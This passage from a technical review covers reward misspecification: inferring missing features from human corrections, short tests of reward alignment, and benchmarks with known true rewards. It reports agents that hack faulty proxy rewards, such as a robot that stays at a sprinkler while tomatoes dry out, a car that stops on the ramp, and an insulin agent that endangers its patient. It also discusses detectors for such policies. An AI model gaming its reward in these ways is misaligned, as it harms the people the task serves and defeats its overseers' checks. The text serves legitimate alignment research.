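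### Input that no known feature can explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looked for missing features with real people and a real robot arm. Their robot infers the weights of its features by assuming that people choose demonstrations by the usual noisy formula. Most methods fix the rationality β in advance, but this robot infers it together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, a high β fits best. If the demonstration looks poor under every set of weights, the best fit is a β close to zero, which describes a person acting at random. Since people rarely act at random, the robot can take a low β as a sign that they care about something missing from its features. The weight vector must have a fixed length for this to work,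 because doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions.

Twelve people each guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop, and it considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low whatever the weights. One demonstration was enough to distinguish clear cases like these.

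Then the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants' paths avoided their bodies but passed close to the laptop, and these demonstrations gave a low β. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed when a known one varies with it. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with richer sets of features, because some combination of them can explain almost any single demonstration.

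For corrections, the robot needs an estimate while the person is still pushing the arm. It compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the push has a squared strength of 10. If a squared strength of 9 would have been enough, β is 3.5. If 1 would have been enough, β is only 0.39, and most of the person's effort probably went into something the robot has no feature for. The researchers calibrated the method on another 12 people, who pushed the arm once per run. β was significantly higher when a push concerned a feature the robot knew.

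Another 12 people then corrected the arm in four tasks. With a fixed β, the robot treated every push as information about the features it had, so straightening a tilted cup could change how close to the table the arm moved. With an estimated β, it learned less from pushes that its features could not explain. This significantly reduced regret when the relevant feature was missing and made no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. The robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, because estimating β only kept it from changing its other weights.

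### Asking for the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a step for learning the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.

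A neural network learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to states instead of trajectories. Each state should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in one set of experiments, supplies 741 comparisons. The network also learns to give all traces similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original correction to work out the feature's weight.

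An expert taught the robot one missing feature in each of three tasks. With up to ten traces, the robot learned rewards closer to the true ones than a standard method did from the same number of full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states. The researchers suggest that a demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how to trade them off, and that it rarely shows states a good path avoids.

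Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on them were more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm, although an expert still supplied the corrections that set the weights. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can work out what a robot is missing. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. Some features, such as comfort, may also be too abstract to demonstrate. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations alone. The person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task.

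### Correcting actions while the agent trains on the proxy

One can also leave a faulty proxy reward in place and correct the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) alternate between three phases. First, the agent acts, and a person reviews short stretches of its behaviour, 10 steps long in a driving game and 25 in Atari video games. For each stretch, the person can pick one step and name a better action, or give no correction. Next, the agent learns from these corrections. It estimates the return Q(s, a) it can expect after taking action a in state s, and training adjusts these estimates until Q for the person's action is at least 0.05 higher than for every other action. If Q is 1.20 for accelerating and 1.00 for braking, and the person chose braking, the shortfall is 1.20 + 0.05 − 1.00 = 0.25, which training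 reduces to zero.

In the last phase, the agent trains on the proxy reward while still following the corrections, which spreads their effect to earlier and later steps. To get more out of few labels, it also treats its current best action as a correction in unlabeled states. Jiang and colleagues expect the proxy and the person to be wrong in different places, so that each makes up for some of the other's errors.

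In the driving game, a program trained on a fuller reward function gave the agent 1,500 corrections. The agent learned to drive about as well as this program under each of several proxy reward functions, including one that only penalised crashes. Agents trained on the proxies alone had unstable results and often settled on worse behaviour.

The Atari tests used 500 to 16,000 simulated corrections per game. The proxy reward counts every gain as 1, so in the game Hero, rescuing a miner (1,000 points) earns the same reward as shooting a creature (50). In Boxing, 500 corrections raised the agent's score from 2 to 61, close to the labelling program's 66. In Hero, the agent scored higher than proxy-only training when given 16,000 corrections, but lower when given 8,000. These results are weaker evidence about faulty rewards than they seem, because the labelling programs had learned from the same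 proxy. In Boxing, the program had trained for 10 million steps and the agent for only 500,000, so the corrections mostly passed on the benefit of longer training.

A test with people used 500 corrections, but the number of people isn't reported. In the driving game, with only crashes penalised, the agent learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of its runs. An agent that only imitated the corrections drove more slowly and crashed in 41%. This approach can improve behaviour without anyone finding out what is wrong with the proxy, but the proxy stays wrong, so an agent later trained on it alone could make the same mistakes.

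### A wrong reward or a wrong model of the person

These methods all compare what a person does with what a model of that person predicts, and a fault in the model can look just like a fault in the reward. Bobu and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the distance to the table at every point of the path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to just above the table at once and then moved it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural. Although the robot had the right feature, a single demonstration looked clumsy and left the weights uncertain. All 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right weights. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and they recommend collecting more, and more varied, input.

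As another remedy, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the simulated expert review each demonstration and say which of the agent's departures from it were unacceptable. This removed the false alarms, but in FlappyBird with the lenient expert it lowered the agent's score to −373, worse than never asking for help. The expert had correctly approved the agent's choices in the states it was shown, so the agent stopped asking for help there and flew on into dangerous states that no demonstration had covered.

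Jiang and colleagues rely on the proxy to offset people's mistakes, and they tested this with two kinds of bad corrections. When they replaced some corrections with random actions, the agent coped well as long as fewer than a quarter were random. When the corrections came from less skilled programs, the agent still overcame the flaws in most cases, but more corrections tended to make it worse. As labels accumulate, random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent error, like that of the driver who has never heard of route A, looks more and more like a preference.

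People who are still learning a task also make consistent errors, at least for a while. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person, for instance someone still discovering which films they like. The observer sees the person's choices but not how rewarding they were. The paper proves results under two assumptions about how the person learns.

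The weaker assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who assumes that the latest choice is the best one will then do almost as well as the person. That is enough to discover, eventually, that a proxy recommends the wrong action, but not to recover the reward. Someone who takes the same action every time may value only that action, or may value all actions equally, and no method can tell which. In the worst case, the observer's total error therefore grows in proportion to the number of choices observed.

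Under the stronger assumption, the person chooses by the noisy formula with a known β, and their estimates of the rewards approach the true values. The observer can then infer the rewards from how often the person chooses each action:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) ln(frequency of a / frequency of b).

If a driver takes B on 71% of trips and C on 26%, the observer infers that the driver values B more than C by ln(71/26), or about 1, which matches the true returns of 5 and 4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough, although the guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some actions. The result depends on the observer knowing β. If the observer assumes β is 1 when the driver's is 2, every inferred difference in return is twice the true difference.

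The paper contains no experiments, and the researchers doubt that the stronger assumption describes people, since nobody estimates rewards perfectly. But without some assumption about how mistakes depend on rewards, choices can show only that a proxy leads to the wrong action, not which of its values are wrong or by how much.

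## How few questions can test a reward function (2021)

It is often enough to know whether a reward function leads to the right actions, even if some of its values are off. Brown and colleagues asked how few questions can settle this. They had in mind something like a driving test, which an examiner can write once and give to any driver. The examiner only needs to find out whether a driver drives as she should, not everything she wants.

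### The smallest adequate test

Their standard is the ε-value alignment introduced earlier, which requires that, from every state, a policy's expected true return be within ε of the best possible. When ε is zero, the alignment is exact. This is stricter than asking whether a proxy is misspecified, because a policy can do well from its usual starting point and still act badly in states it never reaches from there.

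A test is a set of questions with an answer key. Brown and colleagues look for the test with the fewest questions that a policy passes with probability at most δ_fp if it is not ε-value aligned (a false positive) and fails with probability at most δ_fn if it is (a false negative).

The minimum size of the test depends on what the tester can assume. Brown and colleagues start with a rational agent, which only takes actions that are optimal under its own reward function. They also assume that this function and the person's reward function are weighted sums of the same known features. Under these assumptions, testing the agent only requires testing its weights.

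They framed the test for agents, which have to answer questions about what they value, but it applies just as well to a written reward function whose weights are known. Anyone can compute which of two runs such a function ranks higher, so the only effort is in collecting the person's answers, which make up the answer key.

### Cutting the space of weights

Let Φ(τ) be the discounted feature totals of a trajectory τ, so that its return is w·Φ(τ). If the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂, a reward function with weights w′ agrees only if

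w′·(Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) > 0.

With two features, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side of it is a half-space. Each further comparison rules out another half-space, and the remaining weights form a cone with its tip at the origin.

When the true reward is known and there are finitely many states and actions, the tester can write down all the inequalities needed for the test. For each state, the tester compares every optimal action with every worse one, using the features the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows the best policy under the true reward. Brown and colleagues proved that if w′ satisfies all these inequalities, every policy that is optimal under w′ is also optimal under the true reward. Departing from the truly best policy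 for one step never increases the expected return under w′, so that policy is also optimal under w′, and no policy that takes a worse action can tie with it.

The inequalities have to be strict because of such ties. If they used "at least" instead of "greater than", a reward function that is zero everywhere would pass the test. Passing the strict test is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. If two routes tie as the person's favorite and the proxy ranks one first and the other last, the agent still takes a favorite route, but the proxy fails the test.

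Many of the inequalities are redundant. If a goal is worth more than plain ground, and plain ground is worth more than water, then comparing the goal with water adds nothing. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, finds such cases. The program removes one inequality and computes the lowest value its left-hand side can take while the others hold. If that value is below zero, the inequality goes back in. Otherwise it was redundant and stays out. One pass through the list removes all the redundant inequalities.

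### Two comparisons on an island

One example is a small grid that represents an island. Entering the goal is worth +50, a plain cell −1 and a water cell −50. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational agent in this grid. One checks that the agent would rather enter the goal than visit more plain cells, and the other checks that it would rather visit plain cells than water.

In the simplest case, the two runs in each comparison differ by a single cell. The conditions are then w_goal − w_plain > 0 and w_plain − w_water > 0.

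| Weights for goal, plain, water | Goal minus plain | Plain minus water | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, −1, −50 (true) | 51 | 49 | passes |
| 5, −0.1, −5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | passes |
| 50, −1, 0 | 51 | −1 | fails |

The last row shows the weights of a designer who forgot about water. They fail the second comparison because an agent with these weights would rather swim than walk. The failure narrows the error down to the weights for plain ground and water, but it doesn't show which one is wrong, since either raising the first or lowering the second would satisfy the comparison.

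Runs that differ in several cells also test how large the weights are. If the choice is between one water cell and a detour of three plain cells, the condition becomes 3w_plain − w_water > 0. A water weight of −2 has the right sign but fails, since −3 + 2 = −1. A weight of −10 is off by 40 but passes, because the agent still takes the detour.

### Counting the questions

The number of questions the agent must answer depends on what it can report. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

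| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 |
| The reward of single states | at most k |
| The expected returns of states and actions | at most k(d + 1) |
| Comparisons of random trajectories | a number that grows logarithmically |
| A full policy in an environment built for the test | 2 |

The second row follows from school algebra. Each sampled reward gives one linear equation in the weights, and k independent equations determine k weights. On the island, one sample from each kind of cell is enough.

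The logarithmic count comes from a proof in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). If each random comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong reward functions, 1/2ⁿ of the original set is left after n comparisons, so seven comparisons remove more than 99% of them. The proof gets this result by assuming that wrong reward functions are spread evenly over the comparisons that contradict them.

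That is too optimistic, because weights that are nearly right disagree with the true ones on very few comparisons. With two features and cuts in random directions, the average share of weight directions left after n comparisons is 1/(n + 1), so seven comparisons leave an eighth, and reaching 1% takes 99. Random comparisons therefore catch large errors quickly and small errors slowly. Choosing each comparison to split the remaining region in half would restore the logarithmic rate.

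### Two environments for every task

The last row of the table gives the strongest guarantee. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built environments are enough to verify an agent for all tasks that share the same states and true reward, even if the actions, dynamics and discount factor differ. This result doesn't need linear features.

First, the tester rescales the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. Suppose a state's true reward is 0.6 and an error of 0.05 is acceptable. In both environments, the agent can stay in that state forever or accept a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state or the worst. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with a probability of 0.55, so an agent with the right reward stays. In the second, the probability is 0.65, so it gambles. An agent that makes both choices must value the state between 0.55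 and 0.65. Every other state except the best and worst has its own gamble, so one policy from each environment is enough to check them all.

An error of at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state guarantees ε-value alignment. With a γ of 0.9, the tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to an ε of 1, on a scale where staying in the best state forever is worth 10. Passing the test proves alignment, but the proof doesn't show that every agent that fails is misaligned. The proof also leaves out agents that value all states equally, which no number of environments can rule out.

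Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of gamble to learn an unknown reward. Their learner first runs a knockout tournament between states. Each round is one environment, in which the agent chooses between the states in many pairs at once. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and another seven find the worst. The learner then varies the odds of each state's gamble by binary search, and four more rounds bring every error below 0.05. The total is 18 environments, compared with two for the tester. In general, the number of environments the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

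Checking takes fewer questions than learning because the tester already has an answer to check. Finding a number between 1 and 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions, but confirming that it is 617 takes one. Similarly, the tester can ask directly about the two edges of the acceptable range, while the learner has to find that range.

The difference between constant and logarithmic is smaller if one counts single choices instead of whole policies. For 100 states, the tester's two policies contain 196 choices that matter. The learner needs 590 choices: 99 to find the best state, 99 to find the worst and 392 for the binary searches. Both numbers grow at least in proportion to the number of states. For a person who has to answer one choice at a time, testing still takes substantial work, about a third as much as learning.

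Learning theory gives another reason why checking a reward function takes fewer answers than learning one. The more flexible a model is, the more ways it can fit a limited set of answers, so the more answers it needs to learn. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, derived a bound on the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward, and it grows with a standard measure of the reward model's flexibility. Checking a finished model with fresh data avoids this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, proved that a fixed model's complexity doesn't affect how much data it takes to estimate how much worse the model does on new requirements than on those it trained on. To estimate this gap within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest guarantee still calls for about 3,500 new requirements, each tested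 on ten examples, and as many draws from the old ones. Brown and colleagues need only a handful of questions because they assume so much about the agent.

### When people supply the answer key

So far the tester has known the true reward exactly, and so could simply give it to the agent. In practice the correct answers have to come from people. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator, where each comparison shows two possible paths for a car near another car.

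A program asks a person to compare pairs of runs, choosing the pairs by information gain, and estimates the person's weights from the answers. It then removes duplicates and drops any comparison in which the estimated returns differ by less than ε, since an acceptable reward function might rank those two runs the other way. Finally, it uses linear programming to remove redundant comparisons, and the remaining ones become the test.

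In the main experiment, a program answered the questions according to a hidden true reward. The researchers collected 10, 25, 50 or 100 answers, repeated each condition ten times, and tried the tests on candidate reward functions, about half of them aligned where possible. More answers made the tests more accurate, but going beyond 50 helped little. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them kept only six of the 100 comparisons.

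Those six questions save work for anyone who has to question many agents. The person still has to answer all 100, because nobody can tell which six matter until then. For a written proxy, a computer can check 100 comparisons in no noticeable time, so the real effort is in giving the 50 to 100 answers.

The perfect score means only that the short test gave the same results as a much longer test of the same kind. The longer test counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on every sufficiently clear comparison from a pool of more than 1,000. The researchers did not train a car on each candidate and measure how well it drove.

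In a pilot study, the researchers supplied real human preferences themselves. The resulting test was at most 72% accurate on a set of candidates chosen to be roughly balanced, where guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers called a reward function aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified, since it doesn't examine states that a sensible policy rarely reaches. Raising ε improved accuracy at first because noisy comparisons caused fewer good candidates to fail. Beyond an ε of about 1, too many bad candidates passed.

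Part of the difficulty is that the program's questions also include pairs in which neither run is good. In the earlier example of three routes, the true returns of A, B and C are 2, 5 and 4. A proxy with returns of 4, 10 and 3 correctly sends the car along B, but it fails a comparison of A with C because it ranks A higher.

Human error is a greater threat. Each answer eliminates a half-space of reward functions, so one wrong answer eliminates the true reward. If a person gets each comparison right 95% of the time, the chance of getting 50 in a row right is under 8%.

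Xie and colleagues allow for wrong answers by grouping comparisons into batches and keeping every reward function that agrees with enough comparisons in each batch, for example eight out of ten. If no batch contains more than the permitted number of wrong answers, the true reward is always kept. Their reward functions are neural networks, so the cuts are curved and the method doesn't need linear features.

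They used it to learn rewards, with a program as the judge. In a simulated walking task with 20% of the answers reversed, the learned reward led to a true return of 447, compared with 402 for a standard method and 473 for the true reward. With 30% reversed, the learned reward led to 417 and the standard method to 277. In these runs the researchers set the allowance to the actual error rate, which nobody would know in practice. In a separate trial with 20% of the answers reversed, an allowance of 30% did little harm, but having no allowance lowered performance sharply.

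Such an allowance can let a flawed proxy pass the test. If two comparisons in a batch of ten involve water, a proxy that omits water can fail both and still pass with eight out of ten. People are most likely to overlook rare errors when they write a reward function, so asking again about the comparisons a proxy fails is safer than dismissing them as noise.

### Features the tester and the agent do not share

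Brown and colleagues consider the assumption of shared features the biggest. They note that the features can be arbitrarily complicated, including features learned by a neural network, and that a test built on imperfect features may still be useful. They also cite work by Bobu and colleagues on robots that detect when their features cannot explain what a person does. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies that approach to robots that receive corrections while they work.

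The half-space test can hide a missing feature. Suppose the island's feature list has no entry for water and treats water cells as plain ones. Two runs that differ only in water then have identical features, and no weights can make one better than the other. If the person still prefers one, that is clear evidence that a feature is missing. But the clean-up step in the experiments discards this evidence, because it removes comparisons with no difference in features. A tester would do better to keep such comparisons and ask the person what the difference was.

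Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the linear features but no longer need to know the true reward. They start from demonstrations by someone who makes mistakes according to the usual noisy formula, and draw many candidate rewards from the resulting belief. For each candidate R they compute the policy's normalised regret,

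(V*_R − V^π_R) / (V*_R − V^random_R),

where the three values are the expected returns under R of the best policy (V*_R), the policy in question (V^π_R) and one that acts at random (V^random_R). The result is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for a random one. They sort the results and find a level that, say, 95% of the candidates stay below, with a margin because the sample is finite. If that level is within the person's tolerance, the policy passes.

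In a five-by-five grid with four features, five or six simulated demonstrations brought this limit close to zero. The limit was meant to help a robot decide when it had seen enough demonstrations. If they leave the reward uncertain, the limit stays high and the robot asks for more. The calculation also works for any policy, including one trained on a doubtful proxy.

### Agents that may not be rational

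Testers can draw conclusions about untested situations from a few answers only if the agent is rational. Brown and colleagues proved that without rationality, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, an agent that takes a wrong action one time in ten in some state has a 12% chance of passing 20 checks of that state. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that finite behavioural tests of language models give no information about behaviour outside the situations they cover.

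When the tester can see only actions, Brown and colleagues use three rules of thumb to choose the states in which to ask what the agent would do. An agent passes if all its answers are optimal under the true reward, so exactly aligned agents never fail, but misaligned ones may pass.

- The critical-states rule asks about every state where the best action is worth much more than the average action.
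- A rule based on the half-space test asks only about states that supply a non-redundant inequality.
- The third rule uses a teaching algorithm from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which picks a small set of demonstrations that together imply all the inequalities, and asks about each state along them.

On the island, the half-space rule tested agents on two states. The teaching rule used a path near the water, including several states that added nothing to the test, and the critical-states rule used many more states. In random grids, the number of critical states grew with the size of the map even when the reward stayed equally simple. The teaching rule was almost always right but needed more questions than the half-space rule, which wrongly passed more misaligned agents.

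A tester can also accept a statistical answer. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how to decide, at a chosen confidence level and with as few samples as possible, whether a policy's value is above a threshold. This works for irrational agents too, but the tester must be able to sample what happens after any action in any state. No such method is likely to cover every case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites computational hardness results that make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use less likely, though restricted cases may be tractable.

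### Environments the tester can actually build

The two-environment test needs a tester who can make any action lead anywhere with any probability, which is possible only in a simulator, if at all. Amin and Singh considered this unrealistic even for their own method, so they studied an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed set of environments, such as ten-by-ten mazes with movable walls.

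Their program picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. This greedy strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged some state's reward by more than 5 on average, when the highest reward was 10. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses environments one after another and has an expert demonstrate the task in each.

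Both methods are for learning a reward function. To test one in a known, finite set of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the inequalities from all the environments, so that a reward function passes only if it is acceptable in each. The comparisons that belong in the test then depend on which environments it covers. For example, a test for a single map where route B is always open should leave out the comparison of A with C, but a test that also covers maps where B is closed needs it.

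## Benchmarks where the true reward is known (2022 to 2025)

In real applications, nobody can check whether a method has found the errors in a reward function, because the true reward is unknown. Researchers therefore build test environments in which they write both the true reward and a plausible but wrong proxy. They train the agent on the proxy and score its behaviour with the true reward, which is hidden from the agent. They also have to confirm that training on the proxy lowers the true return, since otherwise there is nothing to repair.

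When the true reward is known, researchers can also train a second agent directly on it to see roughly how good behaviour could have been, and they can have a program answer comparisons in place of a person. Lavaland and the island grid worked like this on a small scale. Benchmarks from 2022 onward use simulators of traffic, epidemics and diabetes, and most of the repair experiments depend on these benchmarks.

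### Four environments and their proxies

The blocked on-ramp example, in which mean speed was the proxy for commute time, comes from a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. In the version Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, the agent receives 50 numbers at each of 300 steps and outputs ten numbers to control its vehicles.

In the pandemic environment, the agent sees the results of COVID-19 tests in a simulated population and can tighten, keep or loosen restrictions at each of 192 steps. The true reward penalizes a policy's negative economic, health and political effects. The proxy omits the political effects, so the agent keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected.

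The insulin environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent chooses an insulin dose at each of 5,760 steps. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on treatment. An agent trained on the proxy saves money but lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

The last environment is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. One cell contains a sprinkler, and when the robot stands there, it perceives every tomato as watered. The proxy reward is based on what the robot perceives, so the robot goes to the sprinkler and stays there while the tomatoes dry out.

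Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much harm each proxy does by comparing the true returns of three policies in each environment, using the median of five training runs. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
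| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four, training on the proxy produced a worse policy than the reference, even though each proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed definition requires this correlation.

### Where the environments came from

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments as tests of reward hacking. Its fourth environment was the Atari game Riverraid. Laidlaw and colleagues left out Riverraid and added a language-model task and the tomato grid, which comes from a collection of small safety tests that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Later papers often describe the origins of this set imprecisely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, credit the tomato grid as well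 as the other three environments to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt.

Laidlaw and colleagues also swapped the two rewards in the insulin environment. Pan and colleagues had used the financial cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, so a misaligned agent spent too much on protecting the patient's health. Laidlaw and colleagues, and later Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, used health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Results on "the glucose benchmark" from 2022 therefore concern the opposite error to results from 2024 onwards.

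Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also changed the tomato grid, moving the tomatoes to make the task harder and replacing the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the original reference policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the replacement on a layout with only a few of the tomatoes, so it visits three of them and ignores the rest. A method that relies on a good reference policy will look better in the earlier version.

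### More capable agents exploit more errors

Pan and colleagues studied how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards of three kinds. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. Others left out a consideration or replaced it with a different one, such as using mean speed instead of commute time. One measured the right thing over too small an area, counting the speed of cars only near the merge.

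They then varied the agents' capabilities. For five of the nine proxies, the true return fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour, which the researchers call a phase transition.

In the traffic environment, a self-driving car controlled by a small neural network merged onto the highway, while one controlled by a larger network stopped on the ramp. Both networks were trained on the same faulty reward function, but the small one had not learned to exploit it.

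To vary action resolution, the researchers rounded the car's acceleration to multiples of a fixed step. Making the step finer left the proxy return about the same but lowered the true return. In the pandemic environment, they varied observation noise by changing how many people the simulated authorities tested. More testing gave the agent a more accurate picture of the epidemic. The proxy return again stayed about the same while the true return fell slightly, so a designer who watched only the proxy return would have missed the decline in both cases.

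In the example of three routes, the shortcut A has a high proxy return of 10 but a true return of only 2. Suppose the first version of the car steers too coarsely to use the shortcut, so it takes B. The person correctly prefers B to C, and the proxy also ranks B above C, so the proxy passes. A later version with finer steering takes A. The earlier answers are still valid, but none of them concerns A, so they don't reveal the proxy's error there.

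Feedback on a weak agent can therefore miss an error that a stronger agent will exploit, and if the change is abrupt, small improvements in the agent will not reveal the error in advance. Collecting new answers after each round of training reduces this risk, but only for agents about as capable as those already trained. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this problem in the insulin environment, where training an agent for longer on a reward function they had repaired eventually led to worse behaviour. A test of comparisons chosen in advance, like that of Brown and colleagues, depends less on the current agent because it can include routes the agent does not yet take.

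### Flagging a policy that has changed

Since abrupt changes are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting them afterwards. In their anomaly-detection task, Polynomaly, a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one and must decide whether the unknown policy behaves unacceptably, without seeing the true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies as acceptable or problematic, and these labels served as the correct answers.

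Their baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies choose actions. Two of them average this difference, one using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the other the Hellinger distance, which are both standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The third uses the range of the Hellinger distances instead of their average, which can reveal a policy that usually behaves normally but occasionally behaves very differently.

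Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. For the pandemic proxy that omits political cost, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 45%, the average Hellinger distance 60% and the range 88%. For the traffic proxy that uses mean speed, the scores were 53%, 55% and 71%, in the same order. For the proxy that counts speed only near the merge, the range did worse than the averages, scoring 57% while both averages scored 75%.

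Across the five settings tested, the best detector scored between 71% and 89%, but no detector was best in all of them, so someone with a new environment would not know which to choose. Even a detector that scores 89% makes many mistakes, especially when problematic policies are rare. If 5% of policies are problematic, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the acceptable ones, about two thirds of the policies it flags are acceptable.

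A more basic limitation is that distance from the trusted policy alone cannot show whether a policy exploits an error in the reward or does the task in a better way. A person still has to look at the behaviour to tell, so this kind of detector is most useful for deciding when to ask for feedback.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

The same kind of measurement can also be used during training, in the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use to keep an agent close to its reference policy. The penalty needs no human feedback beyond what went into the proxy reward and the reference policy.

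The penalty depends on a policy's occupancy measure, μ_π(s, a), which is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The chi-squared divergence compares this with the occupancy measure of the reference policy:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1,

where the sum covers all states and actions. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and infinite if the agent ever does something that the reference policy never does. The agent then maximises

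J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy. The penalty gets stronger as the correlation gets weaker. In this part of the theory, J is an average reward per step.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that any policy that stays within the states and actions of the reference policy satisfies

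[J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · {[J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)}.

If the agent's gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, the right-hand side is positive, so the true return must have improved too. This is because the part of the proxy that does not track the true reward has a limited spread under the reference policy. The agent can gain from that part only by changing how often it visits certain states, and χ² measures the size of that change.

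Suppose a reference driver takes route A on 2% of trips and B and C on 49% each. The routes have proxy returns of 10, 6 and 3 and true returns of 2, 5 and 4, so the correlation r is 0.46 and λ is about 1.5. Always taking A gives a χ² of 49 and so a penalty of 10.4, which more than cancels the proxy return of 10. The best policy under the penalised objective takes B on about 91% of trips and A on 9%. Its true return is 4.7, compared with 4.45 for the reference driver and 2 for an agent that follows the proxy alone. The improvement over the reference driver is 0.27, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.15. The agent still takes A more often than the reference driver did, because the penalty doesn't correct the proxy.

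### Why states matter as well as actions

Language model developers already penalize a model for departing from a reference model, normally using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues changed both the quantities compared and the divergence used.

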